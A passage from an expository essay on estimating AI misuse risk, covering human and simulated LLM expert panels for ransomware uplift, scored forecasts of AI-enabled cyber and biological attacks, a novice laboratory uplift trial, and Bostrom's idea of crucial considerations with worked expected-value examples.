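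Drawing all factors from one expert does not capture every dependence between them. If an expert is unsure how useful AI is for writing malware, that uncertainty should affect their estimates for several steps of the attack. Jackson and colleagues observe that most current risk models assume independent factors, and that this is rarely justified. Modelling the dependences takes a lot of work because the number of possible pairs grows quickly, from 10 with five factors to 45 with ten.

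### The nine-expert ransomware panel

Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts with a track record in the field or experience of similar studies, and nine agreed to take part. They asked each expert for 50 estimates, covering ten factors at five levels of AI ability. The panel followed the IDEA protocol, and superforecasters led the online discussion between the two rounds. The process takes weeks or months of part-time work, and the researchers ran it for only one of their nine scenarios.

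The experts disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark task became harder, while their disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same. This may show that nobody knows how many people would take up crime if AI made it easier. The difference may also arise partly because probabilities cannot exceed 100%, so an expert who can multiply the number of gangs by ten cannot do the same to a 40% chance of success.

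A few answers were odd. One expert gave a figure for AI-assisted attackers that was a third of the baseline without AI, apparently without noticing the baseline. Another gave the same figure on one factor for all five levels of AI ability.

The researchers also checked whether experts were less certain when they disagreed with the panel. For each expert, they calculated the correlation between the width of the expert's ranges and the distance of the best guesses from the group average. A correlation close to 1 would mean that the expert consistently gave wider ranges when further from the others. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38, so some experts were about as sure of their unusual answers as of their ordinary ones. They were not necessarily overconfident, because a specialist may have good reason to be sure of an unpopular answer. But equal weighting counts an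 expert with unjustifiably narrow ranges as much as anyone else.

The resulting distribution of losses was so skewed that at least three quarters of the simulated values were below its mean. A few very high combinations therefore had a large effect on the headline figure, as the 10% answer did in the payment example.

### Simulated experts for the other eight scenarios

Nine scenarios would have required thousands of estimates, so Murray and colleagues also had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. The model first broke each benchmark task into steps, then considered what an AI system able to do those steps could contribute to the attack, and gave an estimate with a range. A second round made little difference, so the researchers used only one round.

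The simulated and human panels both estimated the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human figures on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70%. These gaps compound in the model, so the human panel's estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times the simulated panel's. The simulated experts also disagreed less with one another. Unlike the human experts, they did not consistently give wider ranges for more capable AI.

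The simulated experts sometimes estimated less uplift for a harder task than for an easier one, although they were told in the prompt that the AI system could also do every easier task. The human experts were more consistent, perhaps because they saw all five tasks at once and felt their estimates should rise with task difficulty.

In the models of espionage by leading states and ransomware against large firms, AI reduced the expected damage. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts' view that current AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. The rest of the reduction came from replacing wide, lopsided baseline ranges with the simulated experts' narrow, symmetrical ones. For example, suppose the baseline for some quantity has a minimum of 0, a most likely value of 10 and a maximum of 100, which gives a PERT mean of 23. If a simulated expert raises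 the most likely value to 12 but gives a minimum of 8 and a maximum of 16, the mean falls by almost half, to 12, even though the expert expected an increase.

One cybersecurity expert reviewed all the simulated uplift values for implausible answers. The researchers still advise against using the figures directly for decisions.

### Tests of Scalable Delphi

In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz tested simulated panels more thoroughly. They used AI models as the experts and as a mediator that summarises the first round. Nobody knows the true values of most quantities in a risk model, so they began with AI systems' scores on three hacking benchmarks, which they could check. They hid one system's score, gave five simulated experts the other scores and a description of each system, and asked them to estimate the missing score.

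Estimates made with GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true scores, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. The average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for always guessing the average of the other scores. Memory does not seem to explain this accuracy, because the models' errors were about three to four times as large when they were asked to recall the scores on one benchmark without any other information.

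The highest correlations slightly overstate how well the method works. On BountyBench, AI systems are much better at fixing flaws than at finding them, so an estimator can do fairly well just by knowing the type of task. Within a single type of task, the average correlation was 0.71. The simulated experts' ranges also contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark, so their best guesses were more reliable than their stated uncertainty.

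The task is also easier than the one risk modellers face, because estimating a missing score from the scores of similar systems is mostly interpolation. On one benchmark, the panel's estimates were most miscalibrated when the hidden system was better than every system the panel had seen. Modellers face the same situation when they ask about future AI. The test did not show whether the panel could estimate how many gangs there would be or how often their attacks would succeed.

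For such quantities, Lorenz and Fritz could only compare simulated panels with human ones. They repeated the nine-expert ransomware study and again found close agreement on probabilities. The table shows the final medians for two quantities if an AI system could do the hardest benchmark task:

| Quantity | Without AI | Human panel | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
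| Attempts per actor per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |

Multiplying the medians gives a rough estimate of the total number of attacks, which rises about sixfold according to the human panel's estimates, fourfold according to GPT-5.1's and nearly eightyfold according to Claude Opus 4.1's. Both models' written reasons include the same obstacles, such as police action and a limited market for criminal services, so they do not explain the difference. A modeller also cannot correct the estimates by assuming that AI models generally guess low, because GPT-5.1's result was below the human panel's and Claude Opus 4.1's was far above it.

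A disagreement about ransom payments had a clearer cause. The instructions said that 30% of victims pay and that these victims pay $550,000 on average. In both simulated panels, four of the five experts multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000, while the human experts started from $550,000. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, every simulated expert's first estimate for the least capable AI was within 6% of $550,000. The $165,000 starting point is 70% below $550,000, so the same misreading may account for some of the gap that Murray and colleagues found, although neither study tested this.

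The first version of the ransom question also led to a clear case of conformity. One Claude Opus 4.1 expert had read it correctly and answered $575,000. After the mediator reported that one estimate was notably higher than the rest, this expert lowered its estimate to $275,000, explaining, "I was an outlier on the high side for ransom."

### Cheap repetition and shared errors

The simulated ransomware panel took 11 minutes and cost about $11 with GPT-5.1 or $76 with Claude Opus 4.1. A human panel could hardly have met again to answer one reworded question, and its members would have remembered their first answers. With a simulated panel, modellers can vary the wording, assumptions or evidence and see how the estimate changes.

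Modellers can also withhold evidence from simulated experts, which is impossible with people who already know it. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the AI systems and the benchmark, the correlation between the estimates and the true scores on Cybench fell from 0.97 to −0.22, so the estimates depended on knowing which systems were involved, not just on patterns in the numbers. They also repeated a study of ice sheets and sea level with observations made after the original panel met, and GPT-5.1's medians fell by 11% to 28%. Modellers could update a misuse estimate in the same way after a new kind of attack, though a change in the estimate would not show that it had improved.

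The main weakness is that the five simulated experts are not independent sources. In the ransomware study, first-round estimates differed by 2.4 percentage points between personas on the same AI model, and by 4.8 between AI models given the same persona. After the mediator's summary, the difference between personas fell to 0.5 points, but the difference between models was still 4.4. In a separate test, replacing the specialists with five identical superforecasters changed the average estimate by no more than 3 points. A persona seems to affect an AI model's explanation more than its estimate. Agreement among five personas is therefore weak evidence, and a modeller who wants a realistic spread should use several AI models and keep the first-round answers.

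Different AI models may still share errors, because they learn from much of the same text. If security companies' reports exaggerate how much criminals use AI, every model may repeat the exaggeration. Human experts read these reports too, but some have also investigated attacks that nobody wrote about. Jackson and colleagues also worry about circularity, because the estimates come from the same kind of system whose danger they are supposed to measure. They expect policymakers to trust a simulated panel less than a human one, even if the two are equally accurate.

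Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that AI models may match or exceed human forecasters in some contexts. But forecasting tournaments cover events that people will soon be able to check, such as elections or share prices, and a model's record on these is little evidence of how accurately it can estimate the number of new gangs AI will create.

Simulated experts can answer far more seed questions than people have time for, which makes Cooke's weights more practical. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied these weights to a panel of different AI models answering exam questions. With five seed questions per subject, the panel got 85.9% right using Cooke's weights and 86.5% using a simpler weighting scheme. With fifty, Cooke's weights did better, at 87.4% to 86.8%. But exam questions have known answers, and a modeller who wanted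 to weight AI models by their judgement of misuse would have as few known answers to test them on as with a human panel.

Until there are more such answers, simulated panels are most useful for preparing and extending human panels. A modeller could run a simulated panel first to find ambiguous questions, such as the ransom question, and to see which factors affect the total most. The human experts could then spend their limited time on those factors, which in the ransomware study would include the number of gangs and how often they attack.

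## How accurate experts' estimates of misuse have been

Researchers can find out how accurate a panel was only by comparing its estimates with what happened. For AI misuse, they can do this with forecasts of when AI models will pass a test, how a trial will turn out, or whether a certain kind of attack will occur within a few months. They can hardly do it for the yearly probability of a rare catastrophe, such as a human-caused epidemic, because a year without one is likely whether the risk is 0.3% or 3%.

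### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

A suitable example is RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025), a question that 67 forecasters answered between December 2025 and July 2026. For the answer to be yes, a state-backed group had to make substantial use of AI to disrupt critical infrastructure in one of 19 large economies. A two-hour outage or a loss of $1 million was enough. The crowd's last forecast was 4%, and the event did not happen:

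Brier score = (0.04 − 0)² = 0.0016

If it had happened, the score would have been (0.04 − 1)², or 0.92.

Forecasters get their best (lowest) expected Brier score by reporting the probability they believe, so statisticians call it a "proper" scoring rule. Someone who believes the probability is 4% and reports 4% can expect an average score of 0.04 × 0.9216 + 0.96 × 0.0016, or 0.038. Reporting 0% would give an expected score of 0.040, and reporting 20% would give 0.064.

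However, the score barely distinguishes between small probabilities. A forecaster who said 0.4% instead of 4% would have scored 0.000016 instead of 0.0016. Only a long series of similar questions, some of which resolve as yes, would show which forecaster was better.

An earlier Metaculus question, *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023), asked about attacks before 2025 in which large language models (LLMs) played an important part. The forecast probability, based on 132 forecasters, was 0.4% when the question closed, and it also resolved as no.

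These good scores are weak evidence of skill, because anyone who always said "no attack" would have scored perfectly on both questions. The published figures are also the last forecasts before the questions closed, when little time remained for an attack. A question can resolve as yes only if someone notices and reports that the attackers used AI. RAND's question also excluded criminal gangs and pure espionage, so it would not have counted an operation like the one Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group had AI carry out 80% to 90% of a spying campaign.

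### The 2025 biorisk study

In the Forecasting Research Institute's study *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Of the experts, 59% knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had a doctorate.

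The participants first estimated the risk without any special assumption. They then gave conditional estimates, supposing that AI models turned out in early 2026 to have one of 13 capabilities. One was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about what has gone wrong in an experiment. For some capabilities, the researchers also asked how far safeguards would reduce the risk. These are the median experts' answers, as reported in Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*:

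| Assumption | Annual risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team on the virology test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The experts estimated that two kinds of safeguards would together remove about 90% of the added risk, though nobody has tested that figure. The first would ban AI developers from releasing the weights of their most capable models and require them to stop users from getting around the models' restrictions. Under the second, major economies would require sellers of synthetic genetic material to check customers and orders.

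The estimates in the second and third rows of the table are hard to reconcile. An AI model that lets half of all non-experts make a virus should be far more dangerous than one that scores well on a test of troubleshooting questions, since non-experts with good answers may still fail at the laboratory work. Yet the experts' median estimate of risk was slightly higher for the high test score. The difference may be noise, but the experts do seem to have treated a high score as a sign that AI would also help in the laboratory.

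The experts were also wrong about when AI would pass the test. The median respondent expected this after 2030, but the researchers then ran the test with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched the best team by April 2025. The researchers thought models had probably also met a second of the 13 conditions, which was good performance on long-form questions about biological threats.

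The 1.5% estimate is hard to score, unlike the missed date. If its condition never comes true, there is no outcome to compare it with, and if the condition does come true, the estimate still concerns a rare event. Researchers can at least check whether experts raise their estimates once the condition holds. The closest evidence is a later survey of 77 other forecasters, whose median estimate for a similar outbreak in 2028 was still 0.3%. The two groups may have held different views, or people asked to imagine one striking advance may also imagine several others, and so give a higher risk than they would if they saw that advance alone.

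### Forecasting a laboratory trial

The later survey was about a randomised trial by Active Site, a non-profit that tests how AI affects biological work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe the trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble making a virus. The researchers gave them a fully equipped laboratory and goals but no instructions. They randomly assigned participants to two groups: 76 could use only the internet, and 77 could also use leading AI models with the safety filters turned off.

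Five people in the internet group (6.6%) and four in the AI group (5.2%) succeeded at all three core tasks, the main outcome. Two more successes in the AI group would have given it the higher rate.

Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict both percentages before the results came out (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The last column below is the AI figure divided by the internet figure.

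| | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% | 2.25 |
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% | 2.00 |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% | 1.33 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

The forecasters' error for the internet group could be due to chance. With only 76 people, five successes are compatible with a true success rate from about 2% to 15%, which includes the predicted 12%. For the AI group, the range is about 1% to 13%. The predicted 27% is far above that range, and the superforecasters' 16% is also above it.

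### Were superforecasters better than experts?

Superforecasters' estimates were closest to both percentages, followed by those of biosecurity experts and then virologists. Virologists, who do this work for a living, may have been the least accurate because they had forgotten how hard it was to learn, though the survey did not test this explanation.

The ranking is also noisy. Parry and colleagues found no statistically significant differences at the 5% level when they compared virologists with everyone else, and superforecasters with both groups of experts. When they redrew the sample many times at random, the groups kept the same order for both percentages in just over three quarters of the draws. Both true percentages were low, so any group inclined to give low numbers would have done well.

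The groups rank differently on the ratio, which a risk modeller would use to estimate how much AI multiplies an attacker's chance of success. The virologists' medians imply a ratio of 1.33, closer to the observed 0.79 than the superforecasters' 2.00. Hong and colleagues later combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI raised success at a typical task 1.42-fold, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval includes the ratio for every group in the table, so the trial was too small to show which group had judged the multiplier best. It did show that forecasters expected too many novices to succeed with AI.

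Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* makes a larger comparison. It scores the 38 questions that now have answers from a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, which had 169 experts and superforecasters. Superforecasters and experts in the relevant field were almost equally accurate overall, but superforecasters did worse on AI progress. They gave an average probability of 9.7% to four milestones that AI systems later reached, compared with 24.6% from the experts. One was gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, to which superforecasters gave 2.3% and experts 8.6%. If this were scored as a yes-or-no question, their Brier scores would be 0.95 and 0.84, both very poor.

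A tendency to expect little change could explain both of the superforecasters' results. It would have helped them in the trial, where AI made little difference, and hurt them on the milestones.

### Why views of outbreak risk barely moved

Parry and colleagues also asked for the probability that people would cause an outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Laboratory accidents counted, so the question covered more than misuse. The median was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

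Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, knowing the trial's results and one another's forecasts. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

Such a small change can be reasonable. The trial didn't measure how many people want to cause an epidemic or how often laboratories have accidents, and its participants were beginners, not trained biologists. It also used models from mid-2025, whereas the outbreak question was about 2028.

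But the median answers are hard to reconcile. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to suppose that a repeat of the trial in 2026 found 25% success with AI and 5% without. Under this assumption, the median estimate of outbreak risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. Yet before the real results, the median forecast had been 27% success with AI, and the median estimate of outbreak risk had been 0.3%. Individual forecasters may have been consistent, but the pattern suggests that some had not connected their view of the trial with their view of the danger until someone asked them to.

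### Test scores and practical help

Experts thus underestimated how soon AI would do well on a test and overestimated how much it would help beginners in a laboratory. The studies surveyed different panels, and much of the evidence comes from a small circle of researchers. Williams worked on both forecasting studies, and Righetti, who built the GovAI model of lone attackers, worked on the biorisk study and the trial. Even so, the two errors run in opposite directions, so adjusting every estimate the same way would not correct both. Raising every estimate because experts had been too slow to recognise AI's abilities would have made the forecasts of the trial worse.

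The errors matter most where a risk model uses test scores to predict harm. A panel could misjudge both the score and its practical effect, and the two mistakes could partly cancel out in the final risk estimate.

Later evidence suggests that AI already helps novices substantially with biology tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of questions and coding tasks. Accuracy was about 5% without AI and over 17% with it, roughly a 3.4-fold increase. The study describes the novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. The one clear exception was a long-form virology test, on which the group with AI scored 0.53 and the group without it scored 0.58. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a September review, concludes that uplift may be much greater for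 digital analysis than for physical laboratory work.

Even in the laboratory trial, AI may have failed partly because its advice was bad. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations with AI. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as making the right choice at one planning stage, done entirely on a computer, but the notebooks showed that only 29 had a workable plan. Twelve people went on to complete the task, so the success rate for the hands-on part could have been as high as 41%, rather than the 21% implied by the original count.

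If poor manual skill had been the main obstacle, better AI models would have helped little. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes, and that the 2025 models did much less well with poorly written questions. They expect trials with newer models could find more uplift. Hong and colleagues also saw signs that AI helped partially. More people in the AI group reached 21 of the 22 monitored steps, and those with AI succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier.

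The forecasters may therefore have overcorrected. After learning the results, they predicted that 7% of the AI group would succeed in a repeat in 2026, rising to 11% in 2030. Half of them gave a figure between 6% and 7.5% for 2026. With 77 participants, one more success would shift the result by almost the full width of that range. The forecasters had just seen one another's forecasts, so their agreement may be only weak evidence that the next trial is predictable. A repeat with current models would settle whether they overcorrected, but Rodriguez and colleagues still describe it as a future study.

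### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Surveying the same people repeatedly will make errors easier to find. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy who give forecasts every month. In May and June 2026, the organisers asked the panel, superforecasters and members of the public about major risks.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%. The question is broader than misuse. Forecasters most often mentioned cyberattacks and AI errors in critical infrastructure, and less often the deliberate use of AI as a weapon.

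The panel's cybercrime question will be easier to check, because the FBI publishes the losses that people report to it each year. Reported losses were $10.3 billion in 2022 and nearly $21 billion in 2025. The experts predicted future losses under two scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical work. The last row below shows losses if they kept growing at the 2022–2025 rate.

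| Reported losses, $ billion | 2026 | 2028 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress (median expert) | 25 | 35 | 46 |
| Rapid AI progress (median expert) | 31 | 50 | 70 |
| Recent growth continues | 27 | 43 | 87 |

The experts thus expect losses in 2031 to be 52% higher with rapid progress than with slow progress. But even their rapid-progress figure is below the simple trend. They may have good reasons to expect growth to slow, since the trend projects six years ahead from only three years of data. In the 2022 tournament, however, individual forecasters failed to beat an algorithm that just extended the current trend, so anyone using the panel's figures should compare them with a trend projection.

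The FBI's next reports will show total losses but not how much AI contributed to them. Losses of $70 billion in 2031 could result from AI helping fraudsters as expected, or from more victims reporting fraud. If AI progress is rapid, nobody will observe what losses would have been with slow progress, so the 52% difference will remain an estimate.

The panel also estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. With slow progress, the median estimate was 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100; with rapid progress, it was 1% and 10%. These figures include causes other than misuse, and no one will be able to score most of them for decades.

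Whether a forecast counts as correct can depend on its exact wording. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released both models.

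### An older forecast of biological terrorism

Forecasts of catastrophic misuse are easier to check when the probabilities are high and the deadline has passed. *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) contains a set of such forecasts. Richard Lugar, an American senator who had co-founded a programme to secure Soviet weapons, sent questionnaires to 132 security experts whose opinions he valued, and 85 replied. He asked for the probability of "a major biological terrorist attack that inflicts numerous fatalities". The median was 10% for the next five years and 20% for the next ten. The averages were higher, at 19.7% and 32.6%, because many answers were far above the median. Of the 79 experts who answered the ten-year question, 32 put the risk at 40% or more, including four who put it at 97% or more.

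No such attack took place by 2015. The ten-year median of 20% therefore has a Brier score of 0.04 and the average 0.11, while the four most pessimistic experts scored 0.94 or worse. A 20% forecast should end without an attack four times out of five, so the result does not show that 20% was too high. The experts' five-year estimates also made an attack less likely than not. Even for a radioactive "dirty bomb", which they thought the most likely attack, the five-year median was 25%, so the median expert thought no attack three times as likely as an attack. Arms Control Wonk (2009), a blog on weapons policy, misread these estimates when it suggested in December 2009 that 2010 would have to be a gruesome year for them to be valid.

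Together, the questions give slightly more evidence. The ten-year medians were 20% for a nuclear attack and 40% for a dirty bomb, and neither happened. If the biological, nuclear and radiological risks were independent, the three medians implied a 38% chance that none of the three attacks would happen. The chance is higher if the risks rise and fall together, as Lugar thought they might. The lack of attacks that decade is therefore only weak evidence that the experts were too worried.

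*Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Baxter, Booker and Scouras, 2024) collects later references to the survey, which show how easily writers can misreport such numbers. Lugar had suggested that the combined ten-year risk of any nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological attack was as high as 70%. One headline reported this as a 70% chance of nuclear terrorism. Another writer reported probabilities of 30% to 40% as an increase of 30% to 40%.

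Baxter and colleagues also quote an objection by the journalist Carl Bialik, who argued in 2005 that arms experts overstate risk because greater danger makes their expertise more valuable. That could be true of some experts, but it does not explain the more recent errors. Superforecasters, whose reputation does not depend on biological weapons being a threat, also overestimated how much AI would help in the laboratory trial. They also gave a higher probability of a major harmful event by 2050 than the AI experts did.

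Accuracy on short-term questions has been little help in deciding whose estimates of catastrophic risk to believe. In the 2022 tournament, the correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of various long-term risks were all close to zero, so giving more weight to the most accurate forecasters would have done little to settle the disagreement about those risks. In the survey about the laboratory trial, the 15 people who forecast the trial most accurately initially put the risk of an outbreak in 2028 at 0.18%, not far from the whole group's 0.3%. Even those 15 disagreed widely, with half of them giving figures between 0.01% and 0.725%.

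## What makes a consideration crucial

A panel's perfect forecast of ransomware losses could still support a bad plan if nobody asked about the plan's main flaw. *Technological revolutions* (Bostrom, 2007) introduced the term "crucial consideration" for what such a plan overlooks. The EA Forum entry *Crucial consideration* quotes Bostrom's warning: "Perhaps around the corner lurks some crucial consideration that we have ignored". If we knew of it, he wrote, we might find that our most careful efforts had been useless or worse.

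### Two definitions and a broken compass

Bostrom (2014), in *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, illustrates a crucial consideration with a hiker who has a map, a compass and a supply of water. The hiker keeps refining the heading and calculating how much water to pour out to lighten the load, then notices that the compass magnet has come loose, so the needle may point anywhere. Reading the needle more carefully won't help, and the hiker can't trust any earlier readings.

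Bostrom informally defines a crucial consideration as one that would overturn our conclusions about how to direct our efforts if we took it into account. His sharper definition holds the standard for judging outcomes fixed and requires that the consideration greatly change the expected value of a high-level subgoal. For the agency that planned to pay for backups at small firms, the standard might be yearly ransomware losses, and the subgoal might be getting more small firms to keep backups. If one brand of backup software proved unreliable, the agency would just choose another, but if gangs switched to selling stolen data, achieving the subgoal would be worth much less. Bostrom returns to the informal definition when the standard is also in doubt.

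The two definitions can give different results. Suppose an agency has one plan worth $10 million and another worth $9 million. A fact that lowers the better plan's value to $8 million overturns the choice but barely changes the expected value. If the agency instead has only one plan, and its value falls from $100 million to $20 million, the expected value changes radically, but the agency should still go ahead. A practical test is how much the agency would lose by ignoring the new fact. It would lose $1 million in the first case and nothing in the second, so neither fact is very important to the decision.

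### Components and deliberation ladders

A deliberation ladder is a series of crucial considerations about the same subgoal that point in opposite directions. Bostrom gives the example of whether to favour more funding for a powerful new technology, such as nanotechnology:

| Step | Argument | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It could bring benefits in medicine, manufacturing and clean energy. | Fund it |
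| 2 | It could also make new weapons of mass destruction possible. | Don't fund it |
| 3 | Someone will develop it anyway, and irresponsible developers would make it more dangerous. | Fund it |
| 4 | Responsible developers are already ahead, so more money would only leave less time to prepare. | Don't add funding |
| 5 | Serious preparation starts only once a large project is under way, and a project that starts earlier takes longer. | Fund it as much as possible |
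| 6 | Superintelligent AI or ubiquitous surveillance could reduce the danger if it came first, and we will have to face the risks of those technologies anyway. | Oppose funding |
| 7 | Opposition would alienate scientists whose cooperation matters more. | Don't oppose funding |

A crucial consideration component is an argument, idea or fact that doesn't overturn a conclusion by itself but might in combination with another. Step 5 combines two of these. The first is that preparation starts late, which doesn't by itself tell us whether to fund the technology sooner. The second is that an early project takes longer because it starts from a lower level of technology. Together they imply that funding the technology now gives us more time to prepare. This gives people who collect expert comments a reason to keep intriguing remarks that have no obvious use yet.

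Step 7 leads to a new option beyond yes or no, which is to work with the scientists and try to add safeguards. Bostrom saw no reason to think that the ladder ended there.

He expects such ladders mainly when people try to do the most good for everyone, far into the future. Billions of people have tried to live ordinary good lives and learned from the results, but nobody has experience of influencing the next million years. By the same reasoning, an agency that sees new ransomware figures every year should face fewer reversals than a foundation trying to prevent catastrophic misuse over a century.

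### A plan that changes sign twice

Here is a shorter ladder with invented figures. An agency is considering publishing its AI tool for finding software flaws so that small firms can find and fix flaws in their own software. Publishing would cost $10 million and prevent $50 million of damage, so its expected value is $40 million compared with keeping the tool private.

Someone then points out that gangs could use the tool against firms that are slow to fix their flaws. The agency estimates a 70% chance of this, with $100 million of extra damage if it happens. In millions of dollars, the expected value becomes

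50 − 10 − 0.7 × 100 = −30

Next, a colleague learns that an equally good open-weight tool will come out within weeks. Gangs would then do most of the damage anyway, and the agency's tool would add only a tenth of it:

50 − 10 − 0.7 × 10 = +33

The agency is back to publishing, but its decision now depends on the rival tool. It should reconsider if that tool is delayed.

A large update is not always crucial. Suppose the agency had instead learned, before anyone mentioned gangs, that its tool would prevent only $25 million of damage. The expected value would have fallen by more than 60%, from $40 million to $15 million, but publishing would still have been better than keeping the tool private. The same drop would have changed the decision if the agency could have spent the money on something worth $30 million. Whether an update is crucial therefore depends on the alternatives as well as its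 size.

### Cruxes, critical uncertainties, key assumptions and unlikely risks

A crux is a question that a particular disagreement or decision depends on. Two officials who estimate last year's ransomware losses at $40 million and $60 million may find that they disagree only about whether to count lost working time. That question is the crux of their disagreement, but answering it would not change the decision about whether to publish the tool.

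A critical uncertainty is a driver that matters greatly and whose outcome is very uncertain, so planners often build scenarios around one or two of them. One example is whether countries that shelter ransomware gangs will start arresting them. Arrests could transform the ransomware business, but if publishing the tool is worthwhile either way, the agency can decide without knowing whether the arrests will happen.

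A key assumption is a premise that a plan depends on, whether or not anyone doubts it. The agency's plan works only if small firms can run the tool on ordinary computers. If the agency has tested this thoroughly, nobody disputes it and little uncertainty remains. The assumption itself is part of the plan, but evidence that the tests were wrong would be a crucial consideration.

Finally, suppose the tool has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing an outage that costs $200 million. This risk reduces the expected value by only $0.2 million. But an unlikely event can still be crucial if it is bad enough. At the same probability, a $100 billion loss would reduce the expected value by $100 million and reverse the original plan.

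The possibility that gangs would use the tool was different from all of these examples. Nobody had disagreed about it, because nobody had thought of it. A 70% chance is not low, and the assumption it contradicted was one the agency had never written down. The categories can overlap later, because the question also becomes a crux once officials start to argue about whether the chance is 70% or 20%.

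### Why fixed questions miss them

The people who write a questionnaire choose the goal, the options and the factors in advance. London and Mohseni (2025) point out in *Learning the Value of Value Learning* that decision theory likewise assumes people have fixed options and settled values. They imagine an arborist and a baker who find a rare orange and both want it. After talking, they discover that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so each can have what they value most. If a questionnaire had asked what share of the orange each would accept, even honest answers would have shown only a conflict.

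The ransomware panel of Murray and colleagues faced the same restriction. An expert who thought gangs were about to switch from extortion to selling stolen data could have lowered the estimated number of extortion attempts, but readers couldn't have known from that number whether the expert expected a new business model or more arrests. An expert who cared more about closed hospitals than lost money couldn't express this in a dollar figure.

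Experts may also lack a concept they need. *Partial Awareness* (2018), a formal study of decisions by people who do not know every relevant concept, includes the principle that someone values two things equally if they are the same in every way the person can articulate. A weaker principle allows for people who prefer one thing to another without being able to explain why. An expert's odd estimate may come from a concern the expert has not yet put into words, which is another reason for a facilitator to ask about outliers before dismissing them.

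In the SaferAI pilot, some experts doubted whether hacking puzzles were a good test of real attacks at all, but this showed only in their written reasons. An analyst could read the reasons separately from the estimates and mark those that reject the question or mention an effect missing from the model. Organisers could also add one open question about what would make the whole estimate irrelevant. But people asked for a number will mostly explain that number, so workshops give them more room to question the plan itself.

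### When to stop looking

Bostrom said that another of his ladders of arguments, about whether to vote, ended only because "we ran out of steam". If the next argument may reverse the current conclusion, it is unclear why anyone should act on it.

One reply is to compare the cost of further research with its expected benefit. *Using social values in the prioritization of research* gives a formula for the expected value of perfect information and credits it to Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer. In simpler notation, it is

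EVPI = E[maxₐ U(a, θ)] − maxₐ E[U(a, θ)]

Here a is an action, θ is the set of unknown facts, U is the value of the outcome, and E is the average weighted by probability. The formula is the expected value of choosing after learning the facts minus the expected value of the best choice now.

Suppose the agency thinks there is a 50% chance that the rival tool will come out. Publishing is worth $33 million if it does and −$30 million if it doesn't, while keeping the agency's tool private is worth zero. Without more information, publishing has an expected value of $1.5 million. If the agency could first learn whether the rival tool was coming, it would publish only if it was, which raises the expected value to 0.5 × $33 million, or $16.5 million. Perfect information is therefore worth the difference, $15 million.

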